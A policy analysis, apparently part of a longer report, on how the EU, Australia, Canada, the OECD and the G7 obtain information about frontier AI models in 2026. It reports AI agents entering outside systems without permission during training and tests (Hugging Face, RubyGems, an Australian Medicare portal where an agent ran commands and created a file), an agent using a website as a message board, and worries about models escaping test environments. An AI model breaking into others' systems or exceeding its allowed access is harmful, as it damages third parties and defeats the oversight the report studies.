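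The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret. If the Commission hires outside experts for the evaluation, it must consider whether they had contracts with that provider or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it must make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious harm to health, safety or other public interests. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

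These powers are broader on paper than any UK AISI has. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The AI Office therefore has no clear right to test a model before release, which British testers often do with the developer's consent. A developer could also keep a model out of the EU, which would leave the AI Office with little power over it under the Act.

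The AI Office also needs staff to exercise its powers. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in June, so J-AISI's figure of about 60 probably included only some of the staff. The Commission has since announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

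### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

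One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said officials wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators got, what companies did with outside safety advice and how they monitored a model once the public could use it. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said some providers had received no request because officials had been in close contact with them for months.

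The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

How binding the first requests were is debatable. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes information requests to model providers as legally binding. Euractiv reports that a company that does not answer can expect a second request and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. If so, a company could let the first deadline pass without being fined, though this would attract attention that might be unwelcome.

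Neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published the replies. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Anthropic had then reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

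*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Euronews report, says that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these were among the August requests or came later. Virkkunen said on 9 October that one subject of the first requests was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape from, a subject that fits the two incidents.

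That day the AI Office's expert panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. By mid-October, the Commission had not found that either company had broken the Act.

The Act exempts testing before release, which may make a breach hard to prove. Some lawyers think the exemption covers both incidents. A Commission official took the opposite view, telling Euronews that the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a real company is arguably in real-world conditions even if nobody intended it. The official's argument seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it.

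*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future. If this is right, a company could avoid reporting even its worst accidents if they involved models it had not yet released.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

The AI Office does not appear to have obtained Claude Mythos in 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got a version of it in September, after months of negotiation with Anthropic.

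The Commission had been asking Anthropic for access to Mythos since spring. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that it had tried for weeks without success. OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber with the AI Office under a voluntary plan. According to the privacy association IAPP, Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

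Anthropic offered ENISA access in late May, more than two months before those powers began. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the two sides then argued for months about what kind of access the agency would get. According to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, Anthropic also told the Commission that it needed the American government's permission. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that on 1 July, after the American order against foreign users, the Commission confirmed that the offer had still not led to access.

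On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, three months after selected partners received the model. He credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the AI Act. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about a week after that model's release.

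Anthropic had made its offer in May, and the American restrictions explain much of the delay that followed. It gave ENISA the model five weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect, which supporters of the Act could cite in its favour. The prospect of a formal demand may have helped to settle the details, but there is no public sign that the Commission ever made one for Mythos under Article 92.

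The Mythos case is therefore weak evidence either way on whether legal power brings access. It does show that the Commission preferred to negotiate even after it could have used its powers. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so the officials who enforce the Act may see the results, though the results would probably cover only cybersecurity.

### National bodies in France, Germany and Italy

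National governments have a smaller role, because only the Commission can enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models. France founded a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in early 2025 by linking four public bodies. INESIA does not appear to have published a pre-release test of a model from Mistral, the leading French developer. Mistral's best-known dealings with governments are commercial. France's armed forces use its models, and in November 2025 France and Germany announced plans with Mistral and the German software company SAP to develop AI for public administration. After the American order in June, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, described the loss of Anthropic's models as the arrival of a "kill switch" and urged Europe to become less dependent. Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms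 and energy, as its main AI regulator, and Italy divided the job between its digital and cybersecurity agencies. Italy's data protection authority has been tougher on a developer than any of these bodies. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks until it added privacy information and age checks.

### Whether duties make cooperation dependable

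The main argument for legal duties is that officials don't have to rely on a company's goodwill or its relationship with the current government. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The Commission seems to have known earlier, though Benifei himself may have learned of it from the post.

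The copyright requests also support this argument. More than 30 companies had failed to publish a summary or answer informal questions while the AI Office was relying on goodwill. Mätzler describes the office's approach in that period as very cooperative, so they could not cite regulatory hostility as a reason for not responding.

But the legal duty did not lead developers to report every incident. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed no incident report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, apparently trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm the attempted attack. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which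 its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack before the AI Office could issue fines. By mid-September, when the Office could do so, OpenAI still had not reported the RubyGems incident. The size of the incident and the vague definition of "serious" seem to have influenced OpenAI's reporting more than the threat of a fine. A clearer definition would probably help the AI Office more than a higher fine.

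Critics reply that a company facing fines will let its lawyers decide what to share. OpenAI's apparently narrow reading of its duty to report fits this prediction. Under the Commission's rules, a company that volunteers a document also accepts that another provider under investigation may get access to it if it ends up in a case file. Usually only named outside lawyers and experts could read the full version, and they would have to keep it confidential, but a developer might still prefer to share less. There is no good measure of how much companies would have shared without the threat of fines.

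The other worry is that companies will release models later in Europe, or not at all. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU an upcoming model that handled both images and text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about two months late, after questions from the Irish data protection authority. Both cases mostly concerned privacy law and happened before the AI Act's duties for model providers applied. ENISA's quick access to Astra suggests that the AI Office's new powers have not yet made OpenAI hold back, but the Office is not much of a deterrent because it has not fined anyone.

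American pressure could keep it that way. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

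## Late notice to governments in Australia and Canada

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI withheld information that the Australian and Canadian governments wanted. One of its AI agents broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the company knew of the break-in for about four weeks before it told the agency concerned. In Canada, it banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out a mass shooting, but did not tell the police until after the shooting. Neither country had a law like the EU's requiring developers to report serious incidents.

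### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, has a portal where researchers can look up statistics. In June, OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research task about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

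The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

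Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June. Documents later tabled in parliament give the time as around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The table uses Australian dates.

| Date, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
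| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese makes it public | 97 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

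Nobody seems to have noticed the breach for most of the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before sending the email, and the public learned of it two weeks after that.

The damage was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither the government nor OpenAI found evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, but according to Anews, its later public account said the model had accessed credentials.

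Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles initially said the agents' contacts with three other public bodies seemed "entirely normal". Within days, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites in general. By the hearing on 6 October, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five of them.

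### Why the notice took so long

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing old tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs. Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

He gave two reasons for the delay after OpenAI learned of the breach. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff on the other side. It also reported that he accepted the response was "not good enough".

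Services Australia could have started repairing its server once it knew that an outsider could make the server run instructions, even without knowing why the model had done it. The wish for more facts is still understandable, since a company reviewing billions of runs will find many odd events that turn out to be harmless.

OpenAI also had an obvious opportunity to tell the government earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in September, about a week before the company formally told the government, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had by then had the breach on record for about three weeks, but it is unclear whether Altman knew about it.

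OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 a.m. to an address the public uses to report security problems. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check on Friday afternoon, and began to validate the flaw on Monday. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The Guardian reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

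Services Australia was the first agency to know of the breach. On 15 September it reported the breach to the cybersecurity centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The national cybersecurity coordinator and the prime minister's office did not learn of it until 19 September. Albanese criticised OpenAI for not giving notice until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The criticism was fair, but his own office found out nine days after that notice because the government was slow to pass on the warning internally.

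### No duty, and no agreement that filled the gap

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to notify the government. Australian privacy law requires notice of some data breaches, but only from the organisation that held the data, and only if the data is personal information. OpenAI held none of the Medicare data, and the agent apparently took no personal information.

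It is less certain that the breach itself was legal. Head Topics says the agent broke no current law, but the Australian Federal Police said only that they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

There is no public sign of an agreement requiring OpenAI to give notice of incidents. Australia's known memorandum was with Anthropic, and its reported terms do not mention incident notices. Anthropic told the October hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website.

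OpenAI did not contact the Australian AI Safety Institute, which learned of the breach from within the government. The institute then contributed to a "rapid review" by the prime minister's department, alongside the cyber agencies and Services Australia. If the institute had dealt regularly with OpenAI, it might have received a call in August, but only if OpenAI's security staff had thought to make one.

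### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and then send regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI also monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if one uses the internet improperly. Kwon said this had allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is good evidence that a company can give fast notice when it monitors its agents, though it is only one case.

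OpenAI is still looking through older tests, back to November 2025. The search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. By 6 October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents. It also promised technical help for the affected agencies and an Australian task force with independent experts.

The government asked for the portal's data to move to a newer, better-protected website. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations from the rapid review and accepted them all, but did not publish the review's findings. Albanese told reporters that Australia would require companies to report breaches, but the recommendation was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation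 creates no duty and sets no start date.

The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and set up an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently. National standards due by the end of 2026 are supposed to specify how companies should notify the government. When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny.

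### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging messages about gun violence. Its staff discussed whether to call the police, but the company decided that the messages did not meet its threshold for doing so, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting.

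Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa later that month. He wanted an explanation and changes to the way the company decides when to involve the police, and he was disappointed by what they offered. Two days later OpenAI promised in writing to use a more flexible threshold, set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and get better at detecting banned users who return. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account, which it had discovered only after the attack.

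Solomon then spoke to Altman and assigned the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's safety protocols. The government had founded the institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

This was an unusual job for such an institute, because experts who can test whether a model will explain how to make a poison do not necessarily know when a teenager's messages should worry the police. To do it well, the institute would need to see how OpenAI's reviewers had applied the threshold to real accounts, including those they decided not to report. It is unclear whether OpenAI has shown it such records.

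Nobody can be sure that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. But the police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns, and they might have considered the messages alongside what they knew from those visits, which OpenAI's staff could not do.

### Who decides what is serious

In Australia, OpenAI had a full record of its own agent's steps, so it could tell that the agent had entered a system without permission without guessing anyone's intentions. In Canada, a customer wrote something alarming, and OpenAI had to judge from the messages whether she meant it. A mistake about a customer could send armed police to the home of someone writing a crime novel, while a mistake about an agent might waste a few hours of a security team's time.

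The main similarity is that OpenAI made the decision alone, and nobody outside the company could question it in time. A notice rule cannot take this decision away from the company entirely, because the company sees the evidence first. But a rule can define what counts as serious, and a regulator can check afterwards how the company applied the rule, for example by reading a random sample of 100 cases that the company chose not to report.

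### What a notice rule has to settle

The rule needs to specify which events a company must report. A rule based on harm would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, which Albanese called minor. For agents, a better rule would require companies to report any unauthorised entry into somebody else's system, whatever the agent found there. Australia's review also suggested encouraging reports of near misses, which would include an agent's failed attempt to break in.

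That trigger does not work for a customer's messages. For those, the rule might require a report when a trained reviewer finds a credible risk of serious violence, even if the attack does not seem imminent. OpenAI has said it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account if it had dropped its strict threshold.

The deadline should run from when the company becomes aware of the event. If OpenAI became aware of the Medicare breach on 12 August, it would have had to report by 15 August under a 72-hour limit, 26 days earlier than it did. Under the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches in the EU's code of practice, it would have had until 17 August.

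A short deadline makes sense because others can exploit a flaw that one agent has found. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. A developer could keep its first notice brief and state which facts were still uncertain. OpenAI could then have used an update to correct its statement about credentials.

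A deadline of this kind would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that period, the law would have to require companies to monitor their agents during tests. Australia is considering a duty to maintain security controls at every stage of development. In the Canadian case, a deadline alone would have changed nothing, because OpenAI knew about the account and had decided there was nothing to report.

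Whom a company should notify also depends on the event. If its agent has broken into a system, the company should tell the system's owner and a national contact that answers at night and at weekends. The contact can then inform ministers and the AI safety institute. With such a contact, the prime minister's office might have learned of OpenAI's email within a few hours instead of nine days. A company should report a threat of violence directly to the police. An AI safety institute has no reason to receive a named person's messages, but it could use anonymous figures on how many accounts the company reviewed and how many it reported.

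Finally, the rule has to protect the information in each notice. A notice about the Medicare portal would have described a flaw that criminals could use until Services Australia repaired it. The tabled documents show that government staff also worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. The rule could let the system's owner ask for a short, fixed delay before publication. A notice about a customer contains private messages, so the company should send only the relevant ones. The police should not keep them if they find no threat.

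### What worries the companies

Both companies said they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. Kwon said it would set "clear expectations", since OpenAI had been trying to invent its own standard for voluntary notices. That reason is believable, even though a company risks little by supporting such a law in front of angry politicians. A clear rule would also spare the company's staff from arguing about each case.

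Privacy is a bigger problem for reports about users. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and violent thoughts they would never act on, and some would stop asking for help if they thought the police might read their messages. Canadian privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, so it did not prevent OpenAI from calling the police. But a duty to report every credible risk would go much further than this permission, which covers only emergencies.

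False alarms would be common even with careful reviewers. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent messages and ten of the users are planning an attack. If reviewers report nine of the ten and wrongly report 2% of the others, the police get about 209 reports, of which 200 concern people who were not planning an attack. The police could probably handle that many a year across a large country. If reviewers wrongly reported 20% of the others, the police would get about 2,000 reports, and the nine real threats would be much harder to find.

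Reports about agents raise fewer privacy concerns, but they can expose the company to legal trouble, because telling someone "our model entered your server without permission" is close to a confession. Australia's review recommended considering protections for companies that disclose incidents, modelled on the country's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what a company tells it about a cyberattack. It also recommended considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

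These two recommendations could conflict. If executives might go to prison over an incident, their lawyers will want to know everything about it before the company notifies the government, and OpenAI's wish to know more first contributed to the late notice in August. The government could reduce the conflict by barring prosecutors from using a notice given promptly as evidence, while still letting them use what investigators find independently. It could also make late notice an offence in itself, so that waiting would be riskier for the company than reporting promptly.

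## Company reports and joint tests across the G7 and its partners

A developer that sells its models in Japan, Australia, Canada and Europe may have to explain the same tests and incidents to each government. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish a single report on their safety practices under the G7's Hiroshima Process. The national institutes have also tested some models together. Nobody verifies the company reports, and the joint tests have mostly aimed to improve testing methods. At a meeting in November 2026, France asked governments and companies for broader promises. Japan's prime minister attended, but Japan did not sign the text.

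### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 published the Hiroshima Process's code of conduct in October 2023. It lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, such as testing for risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards, publishing what a system can and cannot do, and protecting models from theft. A company could support the code without reporting how it had followed it.

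In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, to find a way to monitor how companies applied the code. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) dates the G7's commitment to a declaration made in Trento that March. The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

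The questions follow the code's 11 actions. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, they cover subjects including how a company identifies risks, secures its information, governs itself, marks AI-made content and researches safety. A company must answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the whole report on its website under the company's name.

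The OECD checks very little before publishing an organisation's report. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that the organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers. They may ask for supporting information that stays private, but the rules do not specify how they would use it.

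Suppose the questionnaire asks two companies how they test a model before release. One writes that its experts red-team every important model. The other writes that 30 outside testers spent three weeks on its latest model and found two weaknesses, which it has fixed. The OECD would publish both answers. Readers could tell that the second company disclosed more, but not whether it tested more thoroughly, because the first may have done the same work and written less about it.

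Companies that submit a report appear under the "HAIP Brand", a list of their names and logos. The OECD says that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. It can remove a company that has not reported for over a year, has knowingly given inaccurate information or has acted inconsistently with its report. For example, a company that promised to report incidents quickly and then delayed reporting one could lose its place. But the OECD does not look for such cases when it receives a report, so someone else would probably have to alert it. There is no public sign that it has removed a company for this reason.

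### Who has reported

Thirteen companies committed to reporting when the OECD launched the framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The other six were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

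The large Japanese share is not very surprising, because Japan started the process and its ministries have promoted it ever since. Four of the seven (Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and Preferred Networks) also joined the task force on J-AISI's evaluation tool. The American reports are probably more valuable to Japanese officials, because they describe the practices of the companies whose models worry the government most, and officials can read them without a memorandum. But the reports are public, which limits how much a company will put in them.

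The 13 did not include Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral or any Chinese company. Meta's absence fits its refusal to sign the EU's code of practice. Mistral did sign the code, so its absence can't simply reflect an objection to describing its safety work to outsiders.

The OECD published reports from 19 organisations in April 2025, and the first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. It is unclear how many organisations have reported since the OECD revised the framework in 2026.

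The OECD analysed the first round of company reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025. Many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The analysis also found that large technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, and that few other organisations used technical tools such as watermarks to mark AI-made content.

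These findings depend on how accurately the organisations described their own work. The organisations volunteered, so they were probably more careful than those that did not take part. The finding about watermarks is more credible than the one about sophisticated testing, because a company has little reason to hide a tool that it uses.

Reporting may help a company internally even if no outsider checks the result. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participants noticed several internal benefits. As a hypothetical example, an employee filling in the form would have to ask the security team, the lawyers and the product managers what each would do in an incident, and might discover that their plans differ.

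### The 2026 revision

The OECD announced in March 2026 that it was streamlining the framework and has since introduced Version 2.0. The first version was for developers of advanced AI. The new one also invites reports from organisations that provide or use such systems, such as a company that builds a customer chatbot on another company's model. Organisations can submit a report at any time, and the OECD will include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis.

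Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said the simpler process would help small and medium-sized companies in particular, IT-Online reported. This is a reasonable aim, since a small company may have no one assigned to fill in questionnaires. The simpler process would also help customers compare suppliers.

However, governments will not learn much more about frontier models from wider participation. If 200 companies that use Claude or GPT describe how they supervise their chatbots, officials will learn a lot about the chatbots but almost nothing new about Anthropic or OpenAI. To learn more about those two developers, officials would need them to give longer answers, or someone to check the answers they already give.

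### Two joint tests

Through the International Network, governments can learn about models without relying on companies' descriptions. In a joint test, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. The network held its first joint test in November 2024. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, it published its reports in July 2025 on the second test, which covered several languages, and the third, which covered AI agents.

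Singapore's institute led the language exercise. J-AISI took part, along with institutes or officials from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. The institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI judge and human reviewers assessed the answers.

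The models' safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The AI judge was also more reliable in some languages than in others, which is a serious problem for an institute that wants to automate its tests. For example, if the judge misclassifies polite Japanese refusals as agreement, a safe model will get a bad score.

Much of what the institutes learned was about testing methods. They concluded that testers need translations that suit the local culture, pretested instructions for the AI judge, and clearer rules for human reviewers. For example, a literal translation of an American question about tax fraud might mention a form that doesn't exist in Japan. The model's answer would then be weak evidence of how it would help a real fraudster there.

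Anyone can download the two models, so the institutes did not need the developers' help to test them. This allowed nine partners to take part at once, since a company would have been much slower to give nine governments an unreleased model. It also means the test is no evidence that developers cooperate with governments. Mistral and Google could use the results to improve later models, but they had already released these two.

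In the exercise on agents, Singapore led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and UK AISI led tests of their hacking skills. The institutes tested both open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. There is no public sign that developers gave the institutes special access to the closed models.

The institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in which agent did best. Testers have to read the record of an agent's steps and decide how many attempts the agent gets and which tools it may use. Two institutes that choose differently can get different scores for the same agent, and then neither can make much use of the other's score.

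In February 2026 the network published a statement on which points about evaluation its members agreed on and which were still open. This matters to companies because an institute is more likely to accept a foreign test if it agrees with the method. A developer cannot yet take one set of results to ten governments.

### Japan and South Korea compare methods

J-AISI and South Korea's institute held a smaller exchange on 8 and 9 October 2026. On the first day, the South Korean staff presented their policy studies and model evaluations, and the Japanese staff described their trials in healthcare, robotics and other fields. On the second day, the two institutes discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. The South Korean staff also presented their work on multimodal red teaming, or attacking a model with images or sound as well as text.

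This was a useful subject for J-AISI. Its red-teaming guide describes in detail an example attack on a text system, but an attacker can also hide an instruction in a picture, which a text filter never reads. South Korea could learn from the Japanese benchmark project JAI-Trust, which now has eight groups working on problems such as bias, false information, leaks, jailbreaks and agents.

J-AISI has also tested how well models can develop attack code, scoring them out of 16. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. J-AISI described the ability of open models as limited. Both models were already available to the public, so this was not pre-release testing, but it is a much more direct way to evaluate models than writing guides.

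The two institutes said they aimed to build a basis for sharing information regularly, but they did not announce a signed agreement or a plan for joint work. The workshop did not involve any developers, so its value to companies is indirect. If Japan and South Korea agreed on how to test answers in their languages, a company could prepare for both countries at once.

### The G7 fails to agree

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, sought support for the proposal at two ministerial meetings in September and October.

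The United States would not join the other six members in a joint statement, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relayed a report by Politico Europe. Le Hénanff said Washington had asked the others to wait for the results of its own assessment. A White House official called the proposal vague and worried that it would create unnecessary bureaucracy.

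After the online meeting on 20 October, France therefore issued a chair's statement, which does not bind the other members. It mentioned closer coordination on risks, sharing data on incidents and the possible high-level group. The ministers also discussed protecting young people online, according to *G7 Digital Ministers' Meeting Issues Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* (Akinai, 2026). Le Hénanff planned to return to the proposal in December.

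The American objection has some merit, because a second group might repeat the work of the existing International Network. But the network brings technical staff together, and its known exercises have used public models. A group of senior officials could have agreed on whom to call when an AI agent attacks a system in another member country, which the network has not done.

### The Paris meeting

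On 9 November, less than three weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting on AI security for a wider group. According to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), leaders of eight other governments took part in person or by video, along with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of seven AI companies. The meeting ended with a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

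Its main demands on developers of frontier models are to:

- disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks
- support tests by qualified independent evaluators
- build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use
- monitor new capabilities, red-team their models and protect researchers who raise concerns.

The promise on shutdowns is well chosen, because in 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders during training and tests, before any customer could use the models. But the promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it does not apply to a model that people have downloaded. For these open models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that somebody will remove the safeguards.

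The promise on outside testing is weaker. Under the version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) published by Government.nl, companies are to support such testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a developer that gives its chosen evaluator three days for testing could say that it already complies.

The declaration also says that governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluations and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public collection. It recognises the value of sharing "timely information" about incidents but sets no deadline, so a company that waited four weeks to report a break-in, as OpenAI did in Australia, would not clearly violate it.

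### Who signed

Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

| Participant | Attended, according to France | Signed, according to Canada | Signed, according to the Netherlands |
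|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
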